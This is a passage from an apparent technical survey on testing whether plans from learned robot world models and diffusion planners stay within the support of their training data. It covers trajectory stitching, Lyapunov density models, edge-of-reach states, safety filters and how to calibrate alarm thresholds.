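A sequence can have a high density and still be unusual. Suppose an operator chooses between the same two actions at each of 100 steps, independently picking one of them with probability 0.6. The most likely sequence repeats that action 100 times. Typical sequences contain it about 60 times, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100\times0.6\times0.4}\approx4.9$, so the most likely sequence is more than eight standard deviations above the average.

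That sequence is 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 of the likelier action and 40 of the other. But more than $10^{28}$ sequences have that 60/40 split, and together they account for 8% of all episodes. The likeliest sequence has a probability of about $10^{-22}$, so in practice it will never appear in a log.

Statisticians call a sequence *typical* if its log-probability is close to the average for samples from the distribution. Here the average is −67.3 with a standard deviation of 2.0, while the most likely sequence has a log-probability of −51.1. A check that rejects only low-density sequences would give that sequence the best possible score.

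This matters for the robot that trails a power cable past 20 pillars. If operators passed each pillar on the left with probability 0.6, passing left every time would be the most likely plan, but it snaps the cable. A two-sided test would flag this plan, since ordinary drives have about 12 left passes with a standard deviation of 2.2. But the test would also flag many good plans, because a planner that never hesitates or wobbles produces unusually probable sequences, most of which are fine.

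The cap in the Trajectory Autoencoding Planner partly avoids this problem, because a plan already above the threshold gains nothing from being more probable. Setting $\beta=0.5$ removes that advantage. On one dataset from a hopping robot, choosing the likeliest plan scored 3.0, compared with 27.6 for ordinary imitation of the same data and 87.3 for the planner with $\beta=0.05$. The methods also differ in other ways, but always doing the likeliest thing can evidently produce behaviour unlike that in the recorded data.

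Small deviations can also add up to a very improbable sequence. Suppose each of 30 steps has a log-density one standard deviation below average. A per-step check with a cut-off at two standard deviations accepts all 30, and if log-densities are normally distributed, about one recorded step in six is that low or lower. If the steps are also independent, the sum of their log-densities has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{30}\approx5.5$ times that of a single step. The plan's sum is 30 single-step standard deviations below average, or about 5.5 of its own, and only about two sequences in 100 million have a sum that low or lower. Averaging the log-densities over the steps would hide this unless the cut-off became stricter as plans got longer.

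Real steps are rarely independent. An operator who drives faster than most at one moment probably does so for the whole drive. If the scores of any two steps have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the sum is 21.6 instead of 5.5, and about 8% of drives are at least as unusual as the plan. A test that sums per-step scores as if they were independent would therefore reject a fast operator's normal drives. An autoregressive model can learn the dependence and assign a high probability to another fast step after a few fast ones.

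### Models that use only neighbouring steps

Some models fitted to whole trajectories readily generate stitched plans. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, a diffusion model that generates all the states and actions of a plan together. Trained only on straight-line trajectories, it also produced V-shaped ones by joining two straight pieces.

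They attribute this to the network's *receptive field*, the range of steps that can influence the prediction for one step. Diffuser uses convolutions, which combine each step only with its neighbours. One round of denoising can therefore make nearby steps fit together, but not distant ones. Over many rounds, adjustments spread along the sequence, so the whole plan can become coherent without resembling any complete recorded trajectory.

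This also limits what a density score from such a network can detect. Suppose the network's estimate for step $t$ depends only on the noisy plan from step $t-r$ to step $t+r$. The score based on denoising errors is then

$$\sum_{\text{noise levels}} w\,\sum_t \mathbb E\,\big\|\epsilon_t-\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_{t-r},\ldots,\tilde x_{t+r})\big\|^2$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the noise added to step $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate, $\tilde x$ is the noisy plan and $w$ is the weight of the noise level. Each term depends on $2r+1$ consecutive steps, so the supposed whole-trajectory score is a sum of window scores. The delivery robot's morning and afternoon drives share ten logged states in the lobby. If the network's range is nine states, no term ever includes both a state from before the lobby and one from after it, and the joined route scores about as well as a recorded drive.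 Networks with more layers have a wider range, so engineers need to know that range before they can say what a good score means.

O'Mahoney, Yu and Havoutis (2025), in *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models*, tested the explanation with a robot arm. Flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models, learn a velocity that carries noise towards data. The recorded motions formed a cross, each going straight from one end to the opposite end. The model had to plan a motion between two neighbouring ends, which requires a turn in the middle.

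They compared two kinds of network and two ways of specifying the start and the goal. With *inpainting*, the program writes the start and goal into the sequence and the network fills in the rest, so only nearby steps depend on them directly. With direct conditioning, every step receives them. The table shows the squared distance between the ends of the generated plan and the required start and goal.

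| Network | Inpainting | Direct conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (local) | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Transformer (global) | 0.30 | 1.73 |

The most local combination did best and the most global did worst. O'Mahoney and colleagues suggest that a network with access to the whole sequence learns to reproduce whole recorded examples, so it does poorly when given an unfamiliar pair of endpoints. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (Lee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar finding by Clark and Shkurti, who also identify local receptive fields as an ingredient of stitching.

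Locality alone was not enough. When O'Mahoney and colleagues left out the random noise they had added to the arm's actions during data collection, their best model's error rose from 0.16 to 0.81. Adding the same noise value to every joint was worse still, with an error of 1.62. They hypothesize that independent noise breaks up fixed patterns among the joints, which makes it easier for the model to switch from one recorded motion to another. Restricting a transformer to neighbouring steps did not work either. The error measures only whether the plan connects the required ends, not whether the arm could follow it.

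### Composing plans from short segments

Some planners make the windows explicit. Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, train a diffusion model called CompDiffuser on short trajectories only. To make a long plan, it generates $K$ overlapping segments $\tau_1,\ldots,\tau_K$ at once, and denoises each one in view of its half-finished neighbours. For a start $q_s$ and a goal $q_g$, Luo and colleagues write the distribution over plans as

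$$p(\tau|q_s,q_g)\;\propto\;p(\tau_1|q_s,\tau_2)\;p(\tau_K|\tau_{K-1},q_g)\prod_{k=2}^{K-1}p(\tau_k|\tau_{k-1},\tau_{k+1})$$

No factor involves more than three neighbouring segments, so a plan can be new as a whole as long as each segment is familiar.

In general this is not the true joint distribution. For two segments without a fixed start and goal, the formula gives $p(\tau_1|\tau_2)\,p(\tau_2|\tau_1)$, which equals the joint probability squared, divided by $p(\tau_1)\,p(\tau_2)$. A more principled rule, which Lee, Luo and colleagues take as their starting point, multiplies the probabilities of the segments and divides by the probabilities of the parts they share. Take the earlier example in which half the drives go A, M, B and the other half C, M, D. The segments A–M and M–D each have probability ½ and M has probability 1, so

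$$p(A,M,D)=\frac{p(A,M)\;p(M,D)}{p(M)}=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}{1}=\frac14$$

This is the share a cloned policy would give the joined route, which no recorded drive took. The rule is exact if the shared part contains everything from the past that affects the future. The rule therefore assumes P1 at every overlap and cannot be used to test P1.

Luo and colleagues evaluated CompDiffuser on mazes from OGBench, a standard set of offline tasks. As in the giant maze of Lee and Choi, the recorded trajectories are much shorter than the solutions. In OGBench's giant maze with a simulated ant, CompDiffuser succeeded in 65% of attempts, compared with 21% for the best value-learning or imitation method. With a single plan and no replanning, its success rate fell to 27%. Planning the ant's joint angles and velocities as well as its position lowered success from 65% to 28%. Luo and colleagues warn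 that errors can accumulate as information passes along a long chain of segments.

### Segments that choose different paths

*Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (Sun, Mishra et al., 2026) traces part of the problem to how planners merge the segments. In its simplest example, each step of a trajectory is a single number. The trajectory starts and ends at 0, and in between stays at either +1 (the top path) or −1 (the bottom path). The model is trained on segments of three consecutive numbers from both paths, but never on a longer stretch.

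A plan of length 4 has five numbers, $x_0$ to $x_4$, and two segments that share $x_2$ can cover it. If each segment's path were sampled independently, the two would match half the time. A plan of length 12 needs six such segments with five shared numbers, and all six would match once in 32 attempts. In practice, segments influence each other during denoising, so the chance of a match falls more slowly as plans get longer. In the experiment, CompDiffuser was reliable at length 4 but much worse at length 12, where many plans jumped between the paths. Sun and colleagues' method stayed largely consistent at both lengths.

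Suppose that at length 4 the first segment is 0, +1, +1 and the second is −1, −1, 0, both familiar. If the second segment overwrites the shared number, the merged plan is 0, +1, −1, −1, 0. Every number in it is familiar, but a check on transitions catches the jump from +1 to −1. If the planner instead averages the shared number, the plan is 0, +1, 0, −1, 0. Every transition is now familiar too, because recorded trajectories end with +1, 0 and begin with 0, −1. The check then needs a window of two steps, such as +1, 0, −1, to find the fault, unless the state includes the step number. These zigzags are new at the join, so a short window check on the merged plan would find them at any length.

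Sun and colleagues also prove that common merging rules generally do not correspond to any density over whole trajectories. A diffusion model generates samples by following the *score*, the gradient of the log-density. In a gradient, if changing $b$ alters the component for $a$, then changing $a$ must alter the component for $b$ equally. These merging rules violate that symmetry because the network predicts the inside of a segment from its boundary, but the planner takes the boundary from the neighbouring segment regardless of the segment's inside.

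As an example, let $b$ be a boundary state and $a$ an inner state that should equal it. The merging rule pushes $a$ by $b-a$ and does not push $b$. If these pushes were the gradient of a log-density, adding them up along a path would give the change in log-density. Starting from $a=b=0$, raise $b$ to 1, then $a$ to 1, then lower $b$ to 0 and finally $a$ to 0. The four changes are 0, ½, 0 and ½. The log-density would have risen by 1 on a path that ends where it began, which is impossible. Such a planner therefore gives an engineer no whole-trajectory density to evaluate, although each segment comes from a proper density model.

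The repair starts from a single quantity for the whole plan, an *energy*, which adds up how far each segment is from what the network predicts given the segment's boundary:

$$E(x)=\sum_k\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big\|x_k-\mu_k(b_k)\big\|^2$$

Here $x_k$ is the content of segment $k$, $b_k$ its boundary, $\mu_k$ the network's prediction and $\sigma$ the noise level. The full formula also gives less weight to states that belong to two segments. Gradient descent on the energy moves the inside of a segment towards the prediction, as before, and also moves the boundary to reduce the mismatch. In the small example, $a$ moves by $b-a$ and $b$ by $a-b$, so each approaches the other. Because the boundary moves too, a segment on the top path can pull its neighbours towards that path.

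Computing the push exactly requires differentiating through the network. Sun and colleagues approximate it by assuming that each state depends mainly on the ones next to it. They compare the result with CompDiffuser and with guided search, which repeatedly redraws candidate plans and discards poor ones. The times are for planning one episode.

| Method | Giant point maze | Time | Giant ant maze | Time |
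|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompDiffuser | 77% | 8 s | 72% | 17 s |
| Guided search, 4 rounds | 69% | 14 s | 78% | 46 s |
| Guided search, 8 rounds | 68% | 29 s | 82% | 168 s |
| Energy-based | 84% | 8 s | 82% | 25 s |

The gain over CompDiffuser in the ant maze is uncertain, since the standard deviations over three random seeds were 9 and 6 points. The exact push raised success in the point maze from 84% to 86% but doubled the planning time.

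Sun and colleagues describe their energy as a measure of compatibility between segments, not an estimate of the true density of long trajectories, so a low energy does not mean that the plan is probable under the data. They use the energy only to correct CompDiffuser's proposals, so the full procedure does not follow a single density either. They also warn that the approximation can be weak when feasibility depends on history, as it does for the loaded robot.

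### Averages of incompatible plans

Lee, Luo and colleagues deal with a related failure. If one segment passes an obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, averaging the two can send the plan through the obstacle. In the giant ant maze, only 15% to 60% of CompDiffuser's plans avoided the walls, depending on the task.

Their method adds noise to a plan, removes it again and measures how far the result is from the original. This *self-reconstruction error* tends to be small for a plan in a dense region and larger for a plan between two dense regions, which tends to move towards one of them. The planner follows the gradient of this error while it generates the plan.

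Reconstruction alone can miss a disagreement. Suppose the plan has $x=0$ in an overlap, and the two segments reconstruct this value as $a=+1$ and $b=-1$. The merged reconstruction is their average, 0, so the error is zero even though both segments reject the value. An identity shows what is missing:

$$\tfrac12(x-a)^2+\tfrac12(x-b)^2=\Big(x-\frac{a+b}{2}\Big)^2+\tfrac14(a-b)^2$$

Here the left side is 1. On the right, the first term, the reconstruction error, is 0, and the second term contains all of the disagreement. Lee, Luo and colleagues therefore add a penalty for differences between neighbouring segments where they overlap.

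With both terms, success rose from 69% to 100% in the giant point maze, from 67% to 89% in the giant ant maze, and from 44% to 62% in a giant maze with a simulated humanoid. The humanoid gain is doubtful because Luo and colleagues reported a higher rate, 67%, for CompDiffuser in that maze. In the other two mazes, the advantage over CompDiffuser is larger without replanning. In the ant maze, single plans succeeded 69% of the time, against 29% for CompDiffuser. The new method also plans faster than CompDiffuser because its network processes all segments together instead of one after another.

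### Detecting infeasible plans from their reconstruction

Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, had already tested plans by adding noise and then removing it to restore the plan. They define a plan's *restoration gap* as the average distance between the plan and its restored version. In a large maze, Diffuser's plans that passed through walls tended to have larger gaps than its other plans. Stitched plans can still have small gaps, because Diffuser can restore any sequence made of familiar pieces.

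They also prove that a suitable threshold on the gap keeps both false alarms and missed detections rare. The proof assumes that the model's score, meaning how strongly it pushes a plan towards denser regions, is at most $C$ for every feasible plan and at least $C+\Delta$ for every infeasible one. This already assumes much of the conclusion. The required margin $\Delta$ also grows with the square root of the number of values in the plan, so a single impossible step in a long plan may not raise the score enough for the guarantee to apply.

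Lee, Luo and colleagues measured how well their two terms detect collisions with walls. They drew 100 plans from CompDiffuser in each of two giant mazes, without using the terms to guide the planner. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Maze | Reconstruction error | Overlap disagreement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Point | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

In both mazes, 95% of the plans in the best-scoring fifth avoided the walls. In the worst-scoring fifth, only 5% did so in the ant maze and 15% in the point maze. These scores separated good plans from bad ones far better than the novelty scores of Tian and colleagues did, probably in part because CompDiffuser's plans had not gone through a long search for a low predicted cost. The two studies also count different failures. A route through a wall is visible in the plan itself, whereas a plan that exploits a model's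 errors can look normal.

Although the overlap disagreement was the better detector, it guided the planner less well. When the planner minimised only this score, it succeeded in 56% of attempts in the ant maze, compared with 79% when it minimised only the reconstruction error. Segments can agree perfectly on a shared state that lies inside a wall. A good score is weaker evidence for a plan chosen to minimise that score than for one drawn without it, so engineers who use a score to guide the search need a separate test for the final plan. One candidate is SAGE, another 2026 method. Lee, Luo and colleagues say it ranks finished plans by their estimated value and by how badly a separate model predicts their compressed states.

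None of this helps with the parcel plan if the log omits the load. The segments before and after the lobby are ordinary and match on every shared state, so the plan should have a low reconstruction error and almost no overlap disagreement. An autoregressive model trained on whole drives could give the plan a low probability, because no drive from the loading bay went down the ramp. But it would give the same low probability to an empty robot's drive along that route, which could be made safely.

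## Plans that lead out of the data after their last step

A density score covers only the steps in a plan, not what happens after the last one. Suppose the delivery robot's model makes no errors and engineers know the density of the data exactly. The robot is at a junction. On the left, a conveyor carries it out to a yard from which it cannot return. On the right is a corridor where it can drive around indefinitely. The operators often sent the robot to the yard, but they nearly always switched off the logger once the robot arrived.

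The plan "turn left, ride the conveyor" has support at both steps, and the model correctly predicts that the robot will arrive in the yard. P1, P2 and P3 all hold. But the next plan has to start in the yard, where the model has hardly any data. This does no harm if the job ends there, but a robot that keeps replanning needs a next step that has support. The same problem can also occur where recording continued. If the operators did something different each time, every continuation may fall below the density threshold.

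### Control-invariant sets

Control engineers call a set of states *control-invariant* if, from every state in it, some sequence of actions keeps the system in the set forever. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to training data with density $P(s,a)$, assuming deterministic dynamics, $s_{t+1}=F(s_t,a_t)$. A set of state-action pairs is control-invariant if every pair in it leads to a state where some next action gives another pair in the set. The aim is to find such a set in which every pair has $P(s,a) \ge c$.

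A *Lyapunov density model* (LDM) is a continuous function $G(s,a)$ that meets two conditions:

1. For every pair $(s,a)$, there is a next action $a'$ with $G(F(s,a),a')\le G(s,a)$.
2. For every pair, $G(s,a)\ge-\log P(s,a)$.

By condition 2, every pair with $G(s,a)\le-\log c$ has a density of at least $c$. By condition 1, the robot can always choose a next action that keeps $G$ from rising, so it can stay among these pairs forever. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which serve as a kind of energy in control theory. If a controller can always keep this energy from rising, the system stays near its resting point.

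Many functions meet both conditions, and some are so large that they rule out nearly every action. The least restrictive one is

$$G(s_0,a_0)=\min_{a_1,a_2,\ldots}\;\max_{t\ge0}\;\big[-\log P(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

This assumes the best possible later actions and takes the worst moment along the way. To compute it, start with $G_0=-\log P$ and repeat the update, or *backup*,

$$G_{k+1}(s,a)=\max\Big\{-\log P(s,a),\;\min_{a'}G_k\big(F(s,a),a'\big)\Big\}$$

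It works like dynamic programming for rewards, except that it keeps the worst value on the route instead of the sum. Each round extends the lookahead by one step.

In the junction example, suppose the log contains only the five pairs below and the robot has no other options. The table converts $G$ back into a share of the data, $e^{-G}$, which is the lowest share the robot has to pass through.

| State and action | Next state | Share of data | After one round | After two rounds |
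|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, turn left | Conveyor | 22% | 22% | 1% |
| Conveyor, ride | Yard | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| Yard, drive on | Yard | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Junction, turn right | Corridor | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Corridor, drive on | Corridor | 40% | 40% | 40% |

With a threshold of 10%, a density check accepts both turns and rates the left one higher. After two rounds, the LDM accepts only the right turn.

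In planning, the LDM replaces the density check. The planner looks for the plan with the highest predicted reward among those with $G(s_t,a_t)\le-\log c$ at every step, executes its first action and plans again. If $G$ and the model are exact, an acceptable next step always exists. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the term *recursive feasibility* for the corresponding property of planners whose plans must end in a control-invariant set. In the exact case, it is enough to check $G$ at the last step and the ordinary density at all earlier steps, because the backup then guarantees that $G$ is acceptable at those steps too.

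How much of the data passes this test depends on how it was collected. Kang and colleagues compare two datasets for a system that spirals outwards without control. In one, the actions are random and mostly close to zero, so the large corrections needed to hold the system in place are rare, and the control-invariant set at high density is tiny. In the other, a noisy controller steers the system back to the centre, and the set covers most of the dense region by volume.

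### Looking further ahead

At the junction, checking the density over three steps would have been enough, because the third step of any plan that turns left is in the yard. Kang and colleagues prove that no fixed number of steps is always enough, even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics and the density.

In one example, a robot starts at position 0 on a line of whole numbers. Each action is a number that is added to the position, and the reward equals the action, so the planner favors moving right. Plans have $H$ steps. In half the data, the robot moves left one position at a time from 0 to $-H$ and then stays there. In the other half, it moves right one position at a time to $H$ and then takes one of $K$ actions at random. Each recorded pair of position and action makes up $1/(2(H+1))$ of the data, except at position $H$, where each of the $K$ pairs makes up only $1/K$ of that share.

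When $H=10$ and $K=100$, the common pairs each make up 4.5% of the data, and each action at position 10 makes up 0.045%. If the threshold is set at the level of the common pairs, the plan of ten steps to the right passes. The robot moves to position 1 and plans again. Any ten-step plan that keeps going right from there includes an action at position 10, so it fails the check. Turning back also fails, because the data contain no moves left from position 1. The check therefore first rejects the route to the right one step after the robot could last have avoided it.

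A check over 11 steps would catch this trap, but the same construction with $H=11$ moves the trap one step further away. The LDM rejects the first step to the right because every route that begins with it eventually falls to 0.045%. The robot then goes left and can stay at −10 indefinitely. A check on states alone would miss the trap, since position 10 is as common in the data as position 5.

### Hopping, landing and blood glucose

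Kang and colleagues tested the LDM on three simulated tasks: moving a one-legged hopping robot to a target, landing a spacecraft on a pad, and keeping a patient's blood glucose near a set level with insulin. The datasets had between 1 million and 8.5 million transitions. The planner drew 1,024 or 8,000 random actions and took the best one that satisfied its constraint. Three versions of the planner based this constraint on an LDM, a density model, or disagreement among five learned models, and a fourth had no constraint.

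The LDM gave the highest reward on all three tasks, both at each method's best threshold and summed over a range of thresholds. Without a constraint, the planner rarely succeeded. The density and disagreement constraints did better than no constraint but worse than the LDM.

Kang and colleagues used the failure rate as a substitute for whether a trajectory has left the data, which is hard to measure directly. An episode fails when, for example, the hopper falls over or the patient's glucose becomes dangerously high or low, and such states are rare in the data. The substitute is rough because a robot can leave the data without falling over. The hopper's behavior depended strongly on the threshold. With a loose threshold, it exploited errors in the model and fell. With a medium one, it reached the target. With a strict one, it stood still, which kept it among familiar states but did not move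 it toward the target.

Two details make the comparison less conclusive. Plans were only one step long in all three tasks, so the density constraint could not take later steps into account. For the hopper and the spacecraft, Kang and colleagues labelled the points where episodes ended early as very low density before training the LDM, and some of its advantage in those tasks may come from this information about failures. They report no such labels for the glucose task, where the LDM also did best.

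### Errors in a learned LDM

In practice, engineers have to learn $G$ from recorded transitions, and errors weaken the guarantee. Kang and colleagues prove that after an action the learned LDM accepts, some sequence of later actions achieves

$$\log P(s_t,a_t)\;\ge\;\gamma^{-t}\left(\log c-\frac{R\,\varepsilon\,e^{\varepsilon_p}}{(1-\gamma)\,c}\right)-\varepsilon_p$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average error in fitting each backup, $\varepsilon_p$ is the largest error in the estimated log-density, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor added to the backup. The *recoverability* $R$ is the largest factor by which the density can rise along any route. The fitting error is divided by the threshold $c$, so it has the largest effect when $c$ is low.

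The discount alone greatly weakens the guarantee. With $\gamma=0.99$ and no other errors, a guaranteed density of 1 in 100 falls to about 1 in 290,000 after 100 steps. Kang and colleagues used no discount for the hopper and the spacecraft; their theory allows this in some systems, such as stable ones. For glucose they used $\gamma=0.9$, which weakens the guarantee by about as much within ten steps.

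The guarantee also relies on a complete state. Kang and colleagues extend it to incomplete observations by using the average next observation, which adds an error term. An LDM trained on a log that doesn't record the robot's load would still accept the parcel plan, because the empty robot always continued from the ramp in a familiar way. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) uses a version of the LDM for random dynamics that averages $G$ over the possible next states. This version can accept an action that has a small chance of ending in the yard.

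### Dead ends made by short rollouts

Training can create dead ends that don't exist in the real system. Many offline methods roll a model out for $k$ steps from recorded states, then use an estimated value for everything after the last step. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a state *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it at step $k$ but no policy can reach it sooner. With 15-step rollouts, a corner of the car park exactly 15 steps from the nearest recorded state would be edge-of-reach.

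The program uses the value of that corner to update the step before it, but no rollout continues from the corner, so nothing corrects the value. If the value is too high, the policy learns to head for the corner, and the error spreads back to other states.

Sims and colleagues showed this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and changing nothing else. If model errors were the main problem, the scores should have risen. The table shows results for three of their nine datasets. MOBILE is an earlier method that penalises uncertain predictions, and RAVL is their own method.

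| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |

With the true dynamics there is no uncertainty, so MOBILE's penalty vanishes and no longer keeps the policy away from edge-of-reach states. The same collapse occurred in a simpler test with a point moving on a plane. Supplying the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states used in training, fixed it completely.

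RAVL trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate. Their estimates tend to differ at states they were not trained on, so the lowest one is cautious there. Ni and colleagues' long rollouts are another remedy, because they give less weight to the last state's value. Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties worked on these benchmarks mainly by steering policies away from edge-of-reach states, which tend to lie far from the data. They add that the models for these benchmarks are unusually accurate, and that elsewhere both model error and edge-of-reach states may matter.

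### Filters that keep a robot near its data

A *safety filter* checks each action just before the robot executes it and substitutes a backup action if necessary. One kind, which *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) calls a predictive safety filter, accepts an action only if a backup trajectory still leads to a set of states where a simple controller can keep the system safe. For the delivery robot, standing still on a level floor might be such a set, if the log contains enough examples of braking, but a robot that has to balance has no safe set this simple.

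The filter that Seo and colleagues built for learned models treats a prediction as a failure if the ensemble's disagreement $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. It then computes how close the robot must come to any failure:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u),\;\max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

Here $z$ is the model's internal description of the state, $z'$ is the predicted next description, $\ell$ is negative in known failures, and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. Training also applies a discount. Apart from the sign, this is the LDM's backup with disagreement in place of density. It rejects an action that is familiar now but leads inevitably to unfamiliar actions.

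They tested the filter on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions. Without a filter, 41% of attempts failed. A filter covering only the recorded kinds of failure reduced this to 30%, and adding disagreement reduced it to 20%, but the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%. The choice of threshold matters here too, since raising it by 0.3 in a simpler driving task cut the share of unsafe states the filter detected from 95% to 43%.

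The backup policy is also learned from data, and using it often can take the robot into states that the data doesn't cover. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), one of five trained filters switched to its backup too readily and broke the safety rules in 22% of 50 trials, against 2% for another filter. The paper attributes these failures to the backup policy reaching states outside its training data. Merged states also cause problems for filters, and *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter has to treat a safe and an unsafe state alike if they share one description.

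Staying near the data does not help if the world has changed since the data were recorded. *When World Models Lie* tested a simulated car in a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Every position and steering command was familiar, so the models' predictions still agreed, and the filter of Seo and colleagues did not stop the car from hitting an obstacle. When the model no longer matched the simulator in a harder task with a robot arm, the same filter had the fewest failures, but it classed so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

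The paper's own filter becomes more cautious as the measured prediction error grows. In the slippery zone, the error rose at once and the car steered away in time. But this filter reacts only to errors that have already occurred, so it cannot reject a plan before the robot sets off.

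## What a support check on plans has to test

A check that runs before the robot sets off has only the plan, the model and the recorded data to work with. Scoring each state-action pair uses very little of this. The failures described so far call for six tests:

1. Check that the *state* is complete enough. An incomplete state lets a planner unload a parcel by joining two drives, or prescribe fourteen routine doses in a row. Engineers can train a second model that also receives a summary of the past, such as a running total, and compare the two on held-out trajectories. If the second model predicts better, the state lacks something. Someone who knows the system also has to list factors that never varied in the data, such as the load on the ramp.
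2. Score each *transition*, including the predicted next state. This catches a predicted jump through a wall. Engineers can measure the distance from the predicted transition to the nearest recorded ones and compare it with the same distance for held-out transitions. The round-trip check, which recovers the actions from the predicted states, is an alternative.
3. Score overlapping *windows* wherever the plan switches from one recording to another. This catches a zigzag between two recorded paths. A switch is a place where no single recording stays close to the plan on both sides. A window without a close match is not necessarily faulty, but engineers should examine those few steps, for example in a trial run.
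4. Compare the *accumulated error* with the plan's safety margins. This catches the balancing robot, whose model is accurate at every predicted step. Engineers roll the model out over the plan's full length from held-out starting states, using the recorded actions, and measure the largest distance between prediction and reality. The plan should keep at least that far from every obstacle.
5. Require a *continuation*. This catches dead ends such as the yard. From the last predicted state, some backup sequence has to pass the same tests and end where the robot can safely remain. A Lyapunov density model is another way to test this.
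6. Measure how far the *search* exploits the model. Engineers run the planner on about 50 fresh problems and execute the final plans. The prediction errors should be no larger than for recorded action sequences of the same length. Without executing anything, they can only compare the plan with the predictions of a second model that the planner never used, and both models may have the same gap.

### Six plans and three simpler checks

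The table applies three simpler checks to plans like those in earlier examples. The per-step check scores state-action pairs, and the window check scores short runs of steps. The whole-trajectory check accepts a plan if a model trained on entire recordings assigns it a density above a threshold. The last column lists, by number, the tests that settle each case.

| Plan | Per-step check | Window check | Whole-trajectory check | Test |
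|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid stitched route | Correct | Correct if the recordings share a long enough stretch, otherwise wrong rejection | Wrong rejection | 2, 3 |
| Zigzag between two paths | Wrong acceptance | Correct | Correct | 3 |
| Cumulative overdose, total not recorded | Wrong acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Correct | 1 |
| Optimised plan with in-range actions | Wrong acceptance | Correct only if the combination is rare | Usually correct | 6 |
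| Dead end that operators often entered | Wrong acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Wrong acceptance | 5 |
| Likeliest action every time, with the power cable | Wrong acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Wrong acceptance | 1 |

The whole-trajectory check rejects the optimised plan only because it is new. It also wrongly rejects the stitched route, which is the most harmful error in the table in practice because most useful long plans are new too. In the last row, engineers add the counter of left passes to the state because of test 1.

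### False alarms over a whole trajectory

All of these tests need thresholds. Suppose engineers choose one that 1% of ordinary steps exceed. If the steps are independent, the chance that an ordinary trajectory of 100 steps contains at least one alarm is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

If a check wrongly flags 1% of steps and its false alarms are independent, it will flag 99.8% of the delivery robot's good 600-step drives. Real alarms tend to cluster, which lowers this figure. If all the alarms fell in the same 1% of drives, the check would flag only those drives. Engineers therefore can't use the per-step rate alone to work out how many good plans a check will reject.

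To flag at most 1% of 100-step trajectories, a check can allow each step a 0.01% chance of an alarm. This works even if the steps depend on each other, because the chance of at least one alarm never exceeds the sum of the separate chances. But the threshold for such a low rate is hard to estimate. If the threshold is the highest of $n$ ordinary scores, a new ordinary score exceeds it with probability $1/(n+1)$, so a separate threshold for each step requires 9,999 recorded trajectories. Pooling all the steps would provide more scores, but *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calibrates on whole trajectories because steps from one trajectory depend on each other and cannot count as separate examples.

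Calibrating on each trajectory's worst score takes only 99 trajectories. The threshold is the highest of the 99 worst scores, and the next ordinary trajectory has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding it. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also reduces each trajectory to a single number, to detect failures of a two-armed robot. Prediction errors usually grow over time, so the worst score mostly reflects the last few steps, and a large early error can go unnoticed. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) correct for this by giving each step its own weight in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*. They choose the weights on one set of trajectories and set the threshold on another.

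Neither method is good at catching many small deviations. A cumulative test, known as CUSUM, adds them up:

$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+A_t-\bar A\big)$$

Here $A_t$ is the score at step $t$ and $\bar A$ is its ordinary average. Engineers record the largest $S_t$ in each ordinary trajectory and set the threshold from those values. The table compares the three methods at a false-alarm rate of 1% per trajectory. The last two columns assume 100 independent steps, normally distributed scores and exact thresholds.

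| Method | Ordinary trajectories needed | One step 5 standard deviations above average | Every step 1 standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided rate | 9,999 | Caught | Caught in 28% of trajectories |
| Worst score | 99 | Caught | Caught in 28% of trajectories |
| Cumulative sum | 99 | Usually missed | Caught after about 30 steps |

A check can combine the last two methods by allowing each a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. If the steps are strongly dependent, the divided rate makes the alarm threshold stricter than necessary and misses more faults than the worst score does.

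### Detecting anomalies spread over many steps

Sensor faults often last for many steps. A smudge on a camera lens, for example, distorts successive images in the same way. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) tests whether detectors can identify such patterns. In its episodes, the noise is independent from step to step until a random moment, after which each value depends on an earlier one. The strength of the noise stays the same throughout.

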